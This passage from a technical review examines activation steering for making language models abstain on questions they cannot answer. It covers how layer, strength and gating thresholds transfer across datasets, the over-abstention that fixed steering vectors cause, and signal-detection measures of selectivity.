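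Separation can therefore narrow the search, but only steering shows which layer works. Lavi and colleagues selected layers by steering and ended up near the middle for both of their models and all four datasets. That still leaves several candidates, and the effective strength can vary greatly between them. Hasanov and colleagues also tried a version of their method that works directly on the activations, without the autoencoder. At a strength of 3 on UNK-VQA, accuracy on answerable questions was 33.1% when they applied it at layer 24 and 1.6% at layer 16, compared with 37.5% for the untreated model.

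### Why a good strength can stop being good

An invented example shows how a strength can fail on a new domain even if the vector is sound. Suppose that each question has a score *s*, and that the model abstains with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). At a score of 0, the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and lower scores make answering more likely. Steering adds the same shift to every score, and the strength determines the size of that shift. A sweep on one domain has selected a shift of 2.

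| Questions | Score | Abstention without steering | Abstention with a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Known, tuning domain | −3 | 5% | 27% |
| Known, new domain | −1.5 | 18% | 62% |

In the tuning domain, this looks worthwhile. Abstention on unknown questions rises by 38 points and over-abstention by 22, so the gap between the two rates grows from 45 points to 61. In the new domain, the model is a little less sure of what it knows, perhaps because the subject is more obscure or the questions are worded unusually. The same shift makes it decline most of the questions it could have answered. If its unknown questions still have a score of 0, the gap falls from 32 points to 26, so steering makes the model less selective.

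Reducing the strength would help, but only partly. The gap between the abstention rates on unknown and known questions is largest when the shift places the two groups equally far on either side of zero, which in the new domain means a shift of 0.75. The model would then abstain on 68% of unknown questions and 32% of known ones, a gap of 36 points, compared with a best possible gap of 64 points in the tuning domain. No strength can make up the difference, because adding the same number to every score doesn't move the two groups further apart.

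Retuning can also completely fix some changes in domain. Suppose every score in the new domain is 1.5 points higher than in the tuning domain, so unknown questions are at 1.5 and known ones at −1.5. A shift of 2 would again cause 62% over-abstention, but a shift of 0.5 would restore the original 88% and 27% because the distance between the groups has not changed.

A strength tuned on the first domain can also be too weak for another. In a domain where the model is overconfident and its unknown questions have a score of −2, a shift of 2 raises abstention only from 12% to 50%, even though the vector adds the same amount as in the first domain.

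Unlike in the example, questions within a real domain vary widely, a vector may affect each one differently, and a strong push can cause wrong answers as well as refusals. The example mainly assumes that scores can shift between domains, and Lavi and colleagues found evidence of this. They scored each question by how far its activation pointed along the unanswerability direction, and classified it as unanswerable if the score passed a cutoff. The direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on all four of their reading datasets, but the best cutoff differed between datasets.

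With a cutoff chosen on the original dataset, the share of unanswerable questions that the directions detected fell by 7.4% on average when they were applied to a new dataset. Choosing a new cutoff on 800 labeled examples from the new dataset, without changing the direction, improved results by 2.7% to 23.7%. Performance was then only 2.6% below that of directions built on the new dataset. This looks much more like all the scores shifting together than the two groups' scores moving closer to each other.

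That is encouraging for retuning, but the evidence is about detection, since Lavi and colleagues steered the models only on the dataset that supplied each direction. Their datasets also all ask whether a passage contains the answer, so the results don't show how scores shift between subjects when the model has to answer from memory. Choosing a new cutoff or strength also requires labeled examples from the new domain, which a developer may not have when users ask unexpected questions.

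### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

A direct test would choose the layer and strength on one dataset, keep both fixed, and measure abstention and over-abstention on another. Few studies come close to this. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a vector for ambiguous questions built on the dataset AmbigQA still works on SituatedQA, and vice versa. This suggests that the direction transfers, but it is evidence about the strength only if both datasets used the same one. In work on safety refusals, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, fixed the layer but counted a prompt as successfully steered if any of the strengths they tried worked, so their results don't show how well a single strength would work.

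Hasanov and colleagues chose features and settings for the small model Qwen3.5-2B on SUM, a synthetic set of math word problems with answerable and unanswerable versions, and then applied one fixed configuration to other datasets. They searched 216 combinations of three layers, four strengths, three numbers of features and two other settings. The best combination used layer 15 and a strength of 1, the earliest layer and lowest strength they tried, so a better setting may lie outside the range they searched.

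On three other sets of math problems, the untreated and steered models compared as follows.

| Test set | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Math | 57.3% → 56.4% | 68.9% → 88.4% |
| UMWP | 80.9% → 74.3% | 54.2% → 80.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% → 77.0% | 89.9% → 95.9% |

Abstention improved on all three, so the setting transferred. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.6 points on UMWP, by less than one on MMLU-Math, and not at all on GSM8K. The averaged harmonic mean rose from 71.1 to 77.6, compared with 76.1 for the best of the simpler methods, which withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low. On UMWP, one of these methods, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, scored slightly higher than steering (78.4 against 77.1).

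The same configuration did not help on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. Without steering, the model already abstained on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and answered 48.3% of answerable ones correctly. Hasanov and colleagues found that a simple baseline gave a better balance than steering. They suggest that their features, read at the last token of the prompt, capture problems visible in the question. In MuSiQue, the missing fact becomes apparent only once the model starts to combine the passages.

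Their image experiments show how much the effect of a fixed strength can vary. The table gives accuracy on answerable questions when steering at layer 16 without the autoencoder. UNK-VQA and MM-UPD are both multiple-choice, and the MM-UPD column covers the part of the benchmark where the unanswerable version of each question leaves out the correct option.

| Strength | UNK-VQA | MM-UPD |
|---|---|---|
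| 0 (untreated) | 37.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 61.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 44.3% |

At a strength of 2, the model kept about three quarters of its original accuracy on MM-UPD but only about two fifths on UNK-VQA. A developer who had tuned on MM-UPD alone could have accepted that drop and then found that the model had lost most of its accuracy on UNK-VQA. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because MM-UPD scoring requires the right choice under several orderings of the options, but accuracy fell much faster on UNK-VQA.

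Even so, Hasanov and colleagues' math experiment is a mild test of transfer. All three successful test sets contain math problems, like the tuning dataset, and none includes questions about facts the model may not have learned. Unlike a plain difference in means, their method raises some autoencoder features and lowers others, and it uses a gate to weaken the steering on questions that don't appear unanswerable. A fixed vector without a gate would probably have reduced accuracy on the answerable questions more.

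## What a fixed vector does on new entities, subjects and formats

Without a gate, a steering vector shifts the model's activations the same way on every question. A test on questions outside the data used to build the vector therefore has to count how many known questions the model declines, as well as how many unknown ones. Several studies count only the unknown ones.

### New players, films, cities and songs

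Ferrando and colleagues chose features by each one's lowest separation score across four types of entity, then used them to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They held out 40% of the entities for testing, so the players, films, cities and songs in the test questions had no influence on the choice of features. But all four types did influence it, so the test covers new entities but not new subjects.

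Each question asked for one attribute of an entity, such as the director of a film. Ferrando and colleagues added the feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's message. Using the validation entities, they chose strengths of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the activation.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every time, for all four entity types. The effect was weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the known-entity feature slightly lowered the refusal rate. In one example, the unsteered model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, while the steered model answered that he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

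These refusal rates cover only unknown entities, so they don't measure over-abstention. In one example of it, the unmodified model answered a question about where LeBron James was born, but with the unknown-entity feature added, it replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces.

To answer a question about an entity, the model first gathers information about it at the last token of its name. Attention heads, which copy information between tokens, then move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues also found that steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced the attention these heads paid to the name. If this is the main way steering causes abstention, the feature may behave differently on questions that don't depend on looking up a name, such as ambiguous questions or math problems with a missing value.

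### A larger re-test with a different scoring rule

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering experiment on the same model at a strength of 400, with 400 unknown-entity questions instead of 100. Abstentions rose from 132 to 316.

| Entity type | Abstentions per 100 questions, untreated | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 35 | 78 | +43 |
| Films | 30 | 82 | +52 |
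| Players | 33 | 80 | +47 |
| Songs | 34 | 76 | +42 |

The effect is similar for all four types, as one would hope, since the feature was chosen by how well it did on its worst type. Neither study ran the simplest test of a new subject, which would be to choose a feature using only one type, such as films, and then steer the model on another, such as cities.

The original study searched responses for typical refusal phrases. Che and Li instead had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra sort each response into one of six categories, with the instruction that a substantive answer takes priority over any hedging around it. On 574 responses that two people had also labeled, the judge's balanced accuracy for abstention was 94%. Applied to the same 400 pairs of responses, the two rules gave these results:

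| Scoring rule | Untreated | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 130 (32.5%) | 369 (92.3%) | +59.8 points |
| Judge | 132 (33.0%) | 316 (79.0%) | +46.0 points |

The phrase rule adds about 14 points to the measured effect of steering. Most of the 53 disputed responses probably begin like a refusal and then give an answer, as Kazei's steered responses often did. The two totals for the untreated model are almost identical, so checking the phrase list on untreated responses alone would not have revealed the problem.

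Of the 316 steered answers that the judge counted as abstentions, 105 rejected the entity or the premise of the question, for example by claiming that the entity doesn't exist. The entities come from Wikidata, so most of them presumably do exist. Up to a third of the abstentions may therefore contain a false statement that isn't counted as a hallucination.

Steering also led the model to answer 13 (about 10%) of the questions it had declined without steering. Che and Li always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

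### Whether the model itself uses the feature

These results required a steering strength far outside the range the model produces by itself. On unknown-entity questions, the feature's value without steering had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118.

To test whether smaller values would have the same effect, Che and Li set the feature directly at the last token of the entity's name, on 400 new unknown-entity questions. The untreated model abstained on 37.0% of them. Setting the feature to 15.5, a high but natural value, gave 38.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Setting it to 118 gave 49.0%, still much lower than the 79.0% from the published method, which also steers the tokens after the name. The choice of tokens seems to matter a great deal, though the two experiments used different samples of questions.

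Che and Li then matched 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones, and swapped the feature values within each pair. Without the swap, Gemma abstained on 30% of the known-entity questions and 58% of the unknown-entity questions, a difference of 28 points. Giving each known-entity question the value from its unknown partner raised abstention by only 3.4 points, or 12% of that difference. The reverse swap lowered abstention on the unknown-entity questions by 2.0 points, or 7%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

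The known-entity feature did no better in a test with unfamiliar names. Gemma's accuracy on questions about an entity was 11.2 points higher when the question used its common name than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none.

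Che and Li conclude that the feature's link to known and unknown entities, and the fact that it can be used to steer the model, don't establish that it helps determine whether the unsteered model abstains. They say it may have other causal roles. The published steering may work through parts of the model that respond to very large values but play little part in its ordinary behavior.

This needn't matter to a developer who only wants more abstentions, but it makes transfer harder to predict, because the feature's ordinary behavior on a new subject, such as whether it is active on the right questions, may be a poor guide to what an extreme value would do there. Che and Li also cite Vicentino's (2026) replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration.

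The difference in means gave a more mixed result. Che and Li built a vector from known and unknown entities at layer 15 of each model, then swapped the component of the activations along that vector between questions about other entities.

| Model | Known-entity questions declined: untreated → given the unknown partner's value | Unknown-entity questions declined: untreated → given the known partner's value |
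|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% → 38% | 58% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% → 70% | 75% → 72% |

In Llama, steering at a natural magnitude was almost enough to make the model treat a known entity as unknown. The vector clearly transfers to new entities, but the 40-point increase in abstention is on entities labeled as known, so most of it is over-abstention. Some of those abstentions may be correct, because the model can know an entity without knowing the particular fact. The same intervention had a much smaller effect in Gemma, so the same method can produce a strong vector in one model and a weak one in another.

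### When a perfect detector steers the wrong way

A vector can have the opposite of its intended effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the Italian company Alomana, took the difference between Gemma 2 2B's mean activations on 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The model's activations along this vector separated the two sets perfectly, but adding the vector to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

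The vector was almost unrelated to a direction that promotes refusals, with a cosine of −0.06. Galeone and colleagues think it mostly captured differences in the structure of the prompts. This can't be true of every difference-in-means vector, since Itai and colleagues raised abstention in Qwen3-4B with one built from real and fictional entities. The two studies used different models, questions and steering procedures, and it isn't clear which of these explains the disagreement.

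They had more success with a direction built from the weights of the model's final layer instead of from questions. That layer has one row of weights per token, and adding a token's row to an activation makes that token more likely. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Paris". They then rotated the result 15° toward a second direction, built the same way from refusal words such as "cannot".

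The angle was chosen on 20 invented and 20 real entities, where the differences between angles were mostly within the noise. The direction was then tested on 115 separate questions at a strength of 15.

| Questions | Untreated | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Invented but plausible, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | 13% declined | 60% declined |
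| Real and easy (25) | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real and obscure (20) | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real but invented-sounding, such as Vanuatu (10) | 60% correct | 60% correct |

This is better evidence of selective steering than the entity experiments, because it includes known questions and only one of the 55 real questions produced a false refusal. But the samples are small. A measured rate of 60% on 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of roughly 42% to 75%, and one false refusal in 55 with a true rate of up to about 10%.

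The test also barely covers the hardest case, real people and places that the model doesn't know, which were the only subjects in Che and Li's steering test. Before steering, the model answered every obscure question correctly, so the only real questions it got wrong were four of the ten that sounded invented. Four questions are too few to show what happens in this case.

The direction worked in other models, but at different strengths. Gemma 2 2B needed a strength of 15 and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 5. Llama-3.2-1B already refused questions about invented entities, and a strength of −1 was enough to make it invent answers instead. Gemma 2 9B was resistant to the intervention.

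### Steering in general is uneven

The reversals Che and Li found fit an earlier finding about steering vectors for other behaviors. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets covering traits such as sycophancy and personas, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The main text describes no test of abstention.

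Every question offered two options, either A and B or Yes and No. Tan and colleagues built each vector from the difference between the activations at the desired option and at the other one. They applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, subtracted the model's score for the other option from its score for the desired one at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it has the opposite effect.

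The slope varied widely between questions in the same dataset, and in several datasets it was negative for almost half of them. Steering can therefore do harm on many questions even when it helps on average. Part of the variation came from the format, as some vectors worked better when the desired option was A and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vectors.

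They then changed the prompt. They built a vector with one system message or user instruction and applied it with another, which encouraged or discouraged the behavior. They compared it with a vector built for the new prompt:

relative steerability = slope of the old vector under the new prompt ÷ slope of a vector built under the new prompt

A value of 1 means that reusing the old vector loses nothing. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked under the new one too (the rank correlation across datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but they were weaker on average. They also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for abstention, because a developer would most want the vector to work in settings where the model rarely abstains by itself.

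Later work has found the same unevenness. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved 3% to 50% of examples in the wrong direction, depending on the dataset. Steering was stronger, and reversals rarer, when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in a similar direction to their average. A developer could check this on pairs of known and unknown questions before steering, without generating text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, summarizes Tan and colleagues' results as showing that vectors generalize best when the model already displays the target behavior.

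The 2025 paper also built vectors from the same examples with different kinds of prompts. Cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors performed similarly on average, so vectors that point in quite different directions can still change behavior in much the same way.

### Eleven directions with the same trade-off

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found this pattern for refusals. They built difference-in-means vectors from 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals and other reasons not to comply. None of the sets contrasts known with unknown questions. The closest are questions with no determinate answer, incomplete questions and requests that exceed the model's capabilities. Cosines between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to unrelated.

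Joad and colleagues steered three models with each vector and tested them on the same 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Each half included 50 prompts that the untreated model refused and 50 that it answered, so both refusal rates started at 50%. The table gives the refusal rates after steering for four of the 11 sources, first on prompts that called for a refusal and then on harmless prompts.

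| Source of the vector | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no determinate answer | 96% / 93% | 97% / 93% | 97% / 90% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |
| Requests beyond the model's capabilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Harmful requests | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |

Across all 33 combinations of model and vector, the two rates ended up within 7 points of each other. The gap was largest for Qwen with the vector from questions with no determinate answer. The vector from incomplete questions hardly changed either rate in Qwen. The style of the refusals varied, with vectors from incomplete questions producing short expressions of confusion and others producing policy statements or remarks about the model not being human.

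Most of the vectors therefore transfer very well as a general push toward refusal, but none does much to separate prompts that call for refusal from harmless ones. This is consistent with the shared refusal component that Son and colleagues found and with the threshold account of steering.

The test makes steering look worse than it would in ordinary use. Because the 200 prompts include equal numbers of the untreated model's mistakes and successes, the model doesn't distinguish the two halves to begin with, and a fixed vector has no existing gap to widen. On an ordinary mix of questions, where the model is already more inclined to refuse the questions it should refuse, a moderate strength could widen the gap. Joad and colleagues also report strengths at which most rates are near 100%, where any two vectors will look alike.

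Projecting a single-source direction out of Gemma's activations at every layer removed at most 14% of the refusals on a combined test set, while a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sources removed 81%. The mixture also removed more refusals than every single-source direction in the other two models. This suggests that a vector built from several kinds of question may cover more cases, but the comparison tested suppressing refusals, not adding abstentions to the right questions.

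### Formats one by one

Kazei, Che and Li, Ferrando and colleagues, Galeone and colleagues, and Itai and colleagues all steered on short questions without a passage. There is much less evidence on other formats.

For questions about a passage, Lavi and colleagues steered only on the dataset that supplied each direction. Hasanov and colleagues took a setting from math problems to the passages of MuSiQue, where it didn't help, but their method includes a gate. None of these studies added a vector from closed-book questions to a model reading a passage, or the reverse. There is reason to expect trouble, since a passage may supply an answer that the model never learned. A vector that responds to unfamiliar names, or that pushes toward refusing in general, could then make the model decline a question even though the answer is in the passage.

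On multiple-choice questions, a model abstains by rejecting the options instead of picking a letter, so a vector that makes an opening such as "Unfortunately" more likely may have no useful effect. Hasanov and colleagues steered models on multiple-choice questions about images and found that questions with the correct option missing remained the hardest for every model they used. The gains were concentrated where the unsteered model abstained least. Their method was not a plain fixed vector, and its features came from image questions. None of the studies of closed-book vectors tested multiple choice. Such a test would need to vary the position of the "I don't know" option, because Tan and colleagues found that steering can favor a particular letter.

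No study described here measured abstention in long answers. A model writing a biography may know the person's profession but not the birth date, so it should leave out or flag that one claim and state the others. A single label of "abstained" or "answered" can't capture this. A short response limit can also hide an answer that follows a long disclaimer. Che and Li stopped responses after 32 tokens in their swapping experiments, which is enough to recognize most refusals but might miss such answers. Ferrando and colleagues' method applies the vector only to the prompt. A vector applied to every generated token could damage correct statements at many more points over several paragraphs.

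The evidence is most direct for reasoning mode, since Itai and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern across layers with and without it. In their Pledge of Allegiance example, the steered model mentioned the ambiguity in its intermediate steps before asking for clarification, so the vector affected more than the wording of the final answer. But they used only English questions and tested no new subjects in either mode.

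## Applying the vector only when the question looks unknown

A vector applied to every question tends to raise abstention on both known and unknown ones. A gate first tests whether each question looks unknown, and the result determines whether, or how strongly, to apply the vector. The model can then abstain more often on questions it can't answer and behave normally on the rest, if the test still works on the new subject or format.

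### Why a constant push isn't selective

Signal detection theory separates two things that the abstention rate mixes together. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models deciding when to act, describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the evidence on trials with a signal and on trials without one. The criterion, *c*′ here to keep it apart from the strength *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention and *F* is the rate on questions that don't, then

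*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c*′ = −½·(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A model that abstains on 84% of unknown questions and 16% of known ones has a *d*′ of 2 and a *c*′ of 0. Moving its threshold by one standard deviation raises the two rates to 98% and 50%. The model now abstains much more, but its *d*′ is still 2.

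*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses these measures to compare AI agents on tasks they should decline and tasks they should carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, *d*′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32) while *c*′ rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more inclined to act but about equally good at recognizing when it shouldn't. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, by contrast, *d*′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78.

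If a steering vector adds the same amount to every question's score, it changes only the criterion and leaves *d*′ the same. Strong steering can also lower *d*′. When Lavi and colleagues subtracted their unanswerability direction at a strength of 2, the models abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.2. Adding the direction at the same strength made the models decline nearly everything and left a *d*′ of only about 0.2. These *d*′ values are rough because the rates are averages over two models and four datasets, but the models steered toward abstention had clearly lost most of their ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

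### How a gate works

In its simplest form, a gate has four steps:

1. Run the model on the question and record the activation *x* at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the prompt.
2. Project the activation on a direction *d* of length 1, which gives a score *s* = *d*·*x*.
3. Compare *s* with a threshold τ to get a gate value *g* between 0 and 1.
4. Steer with *x*′ = *x* + *g*·*c*·*v*.

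The direction *d* that detects unknown questions can differ from the vector *v* that steers, and the two can apply to different layers. A hard gate is either open or closed:

*g* = 1 if *s* > τ, and *g* = 0 otherwise.

A graded gate opens gradually:

*g* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*s* − τ)/*T*)),

where a smaller *T* makes the transition sharper. Suppose that τ = 5, *T* = 1 and the strength is 10. A question with a score of 8 gets a push of 10 from the hard gate and 9.5 from the graded one. At a score of 5.5 the pushes are 10 and 6.2, and at a score of 3 they are 0 and 1.2. The graded gate makes smaller mistakes on borderline questions, but it also slightly steers questions that it should leave alone.

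Some methods recompute the gate for every token the model generates. *GAPS* (2026) also gives each number in the activation its own gate, which steers that number only if its current value looks more like the unwanted behavior than the desired one.

Unlike a constant push, a gate can raise *d*′, because it adds information that the model's own behavior didn't reflect. The untreated model in the first section's table abstains on 30% of unknown questions and 3% of known ones. Suppose a hard gate opens on 80% of the unknown questions and 15% of the known ones. If the vector always causes an abstention, and the gate's errors are unrelated to the model's own tendency to abstain, the abstention rates become 86% and about 18%, and *d*′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.0. Most of the remaining over-abstention comes from the 15% of known questions that open the gate by mistake, so that share is the first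 thing to measure on a new domain.

### A direction that transfers better than its threshold

Lavi and colleagues' study of questions about passages gives the best evidence on how a gate's score behaves on new data. Besides SQuAD and MuSiQue, they used RepLiQA, whose documents were written for the dataset so the model can't answer from memory, and Natural Questions, which pairs real users' questions with Wikipedia paragraphs.

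The experiments used versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue in which the unanswerable questions come with a similar paragraph in place of one needed for the answer. Each dataset supplied 1,200 questions to compute the direction, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT.

To set the threshold, they calculated the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions above each possible value, and chose the value where these shares were closest to 100% and 0%, respectively. They scored the result with F1, averaged over the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of questions in that class that the method finds).

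The direction reached an F1 of 75.9% to 96.4% when tested on the dataset it was derived from. A logistic regression classifier trained on the activations did somewhat better there, averaging 86.5% for Llama and 87.8% for Gemma, compared with 83.7% and 82.4% for the direction. On new datasets, the direction did better on SQuAD, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, by 8.14% on average, but the classifier did better on MuSiQue. The classifier fits a separate weight to each of several thousand activation values, so it probably picks up more quirks of its training data.

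Choosing a new threshold for each test dataset raised the direction's average advantage to 9.73%, but Lavi and colleagues recalibrated only the direction. The classifier might also have improved with a new threshold, so the larger figure doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms.

An old threshold can fail much worse than the averages suggest. The table shows the share of questions that Llama's directions flagged as unanswerable, which is also the share on which a hard gate would apply the vector. The shares come from Lavi and colleagues' recall figures, and the last two columns follow from the formulas above.

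| Direction from → tested on | Threshold | Unanswerable flagged | Answerable flagged | *d*′ | *c*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → SQuAD | original | 80.3% | 14.8% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | original | 97.9% | 83.6% | 1.1 | −1.5 |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | new | 76.7% | 22.8% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD | original | 18.5% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD | new | 78.1% | 13.0% | 1.9 | 0.2 |

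With the threshold from SQuAD, a gate would apply the vector to more than four fifths of the answerable questions in MuSiQue, which is hardly better than having no gate. With the threshold from MuSiQue, it would not apply the vector to more than four fifths of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD. Both failures come mostly from the threshold. With a new threshold, directions built on the other dataset worked about as well as those built on the test dataset. The F1 on SQuAD was 82.5% with the MuSiQue direction and 82.7% with SQuAD's own.

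Even after recalibration, a direction from another dataset didn't always match the target dataset's own. For Gemma, the recalibrated MuSiQue direction reached an F1 of only 72.5% on SQuAD, compared with 84.2% for SQuAD's own direction, so the direction itself had transferred poorly.

Lavi and colleagues also applied the directions to two datasets in which questions are unanswerable for other reasons. SelfAware includes questions that are subjective, philosophical or lack a scientific consensus, and CREPE contains questions with false premises from online forums. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46–57% on SelfAware and 36–46% on CREPE. New thresholds raised F1 to 71–79% on SelfAware, close to the scores on the reading datasets, and to 59–62% on CREPE, where the directions are of little use at any threshold. Neither dataset covers ordinary factual questions whose answers the model does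 not know.

Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by hand and found that 26 had the wrong label, so the scores probably understate the direction's accuracy a little.

All of these figures measure detection. Lavi and colleagues never used the score as a gate, so their results don't show how often a gated model would abstain or whether its remaining answers would be correct.

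### A gate in a model that reads images

Hasanov and colleagues did use a gate to control steering. Their method, Dr. No, raises autoencoder features typical of abstention and lowers those typical of correct answers. The gate reads the average activity *u* of the top abstention features at the last token of the prompt and applies the graded formula with *u* as the score. If *A* is the average reading on examples where the model rightly abstained and *B* the average on examples where it rightly answered, then

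τ = (*A* + *B*)/2 and *T* = (*A* − *B*)/4.

With these settings, an average abstention example gets *g* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−2)), or 0.88, and an average answered example gets 0.12, so the gate stays slightly open on a typical answerable question. If all the readings in a new domain were higher by half the distance between *A* and *B*, an average unanswerable question would get 98% of the full push and an average answerable one would get 50%.

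Hasanov and colleagues found the features and calibrated the gate on 25,000 questions built from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They made 20,000 of them unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option. They then tested LLaVA on UNK-VQA and the three parts of MM-UPD.

| Test | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
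|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1% → 80.4% | 32.3% → 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, options don't fit the question | 78.8% → 77.9% | 65.3% → 77.4% |
| MM-UPD, image doesn't fit the question | 76.3% → 75.1% | 78.1% → 84.6% |

Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about one point on MM-UPD but by six points on UNK-VQA, a sixth of the model's original accuracy. The drop on UNK-VQA was larger for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, from 43.4% to 32.4%, while its abstention rate rose from 12.6% to 50.9%.

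Simpler methods that withhold low-confidence answers were again competitive with steering. On UNK-VQA, LLaVA's harmonic mean of the two rates was 38.7 with steering and 37.3 with the best confidence method, and the 95% intervals overlap. MM-UPD's main measure is the share of pairs in which the model both answers the answerable version and declines the unanswerable one. Steering raised this share from 38.4% to 44.4% on average, but withholding low-probability answers reached 48.1%.

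It is unclear how much the gate contributed, because Hasanov and colleagues don't report results without it. Their search for settings included versions with and without the gate, and the gated version did best on the validation data for both image benchmarks and the math problems. Their ablations tested using random features, which removed most of the benefit, and raising or lowering only one set of features.

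This tests whether the features and the gate's threshold transfer, because both came from GQA. Hasanov and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each benchmark, with a strength of 5 for UNK-VQA and 2 for MM-UPD, so the results don't show whether those settings transfer.

They also reworded the "Unanswerable" option on UNK-VQA and report that steering improved the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every wording. One of the three gains doesn't match the accuracy and abstention rates they report. With the option "The image does not provide enough information", accuracy fell from 32.9% to 25.6% and abstention rose from 46.1% to 63.0%. The harmonic mean of these rates falls from 38.4 to 36.4, but the paper lists a rise from 34.8 to 38.4. Unless the rates contain a typo, steering lowered the harmonic mean with this wording.

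### One vector for all questions, or one for each

A gate sets how much to steer, but the steering direction is usually the same for every question. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a vector that depends on the question. For each of a set of questions that need steering, it subtracts the activation for an undesired response from the activation for a preferred one. It then clusters these differences and uses each cluster's average as a prototype. For a new question, a small trained component mixes the prototypes in proportions that depend on the question's activation and adds a correction. A global vector would instead be the average of all the differences.

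The gate doesn't project the activation on a single direction. Weng and colleagues find the few dimensions along which the questions that need steering vary most, and call the space they span *V*. The score is the share of a new activation's squared distance from these questions' average that lies within *V*:

*s* = ‖part of (*x* − μ) inside *V*‖² ÷ ‖*x* − μ‖²,

where μ is the average. If *x* − μ is (3, 4) and only the first dimension belongs to *V*, the score is 9/25, or 0.36. By default, they turn the score into a gate value with a logistic formula fitted on both questions that need steering and ordinary ones.

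The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when each component is removed in turn from the full method. It gives the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and accuracy on the math problems of GSM8K.

| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 48.4% | 97% |
| Global vector, with gate | 50.9% | 94% |
| Question-specific vectors, no gate | 54.8% | 34% |
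| Question-specific vectors, with gate | 54.3% | 95% |

With question-specific vectors, the model answered 14 more of the 409 test questions truthfully than with the global vector. This modest gain suggests that different questions may need different corrections for hallucination. Applying the vector only when the question looked unknown made almost no difference on TruthfulQA, but without this gate the model could no longer do math.

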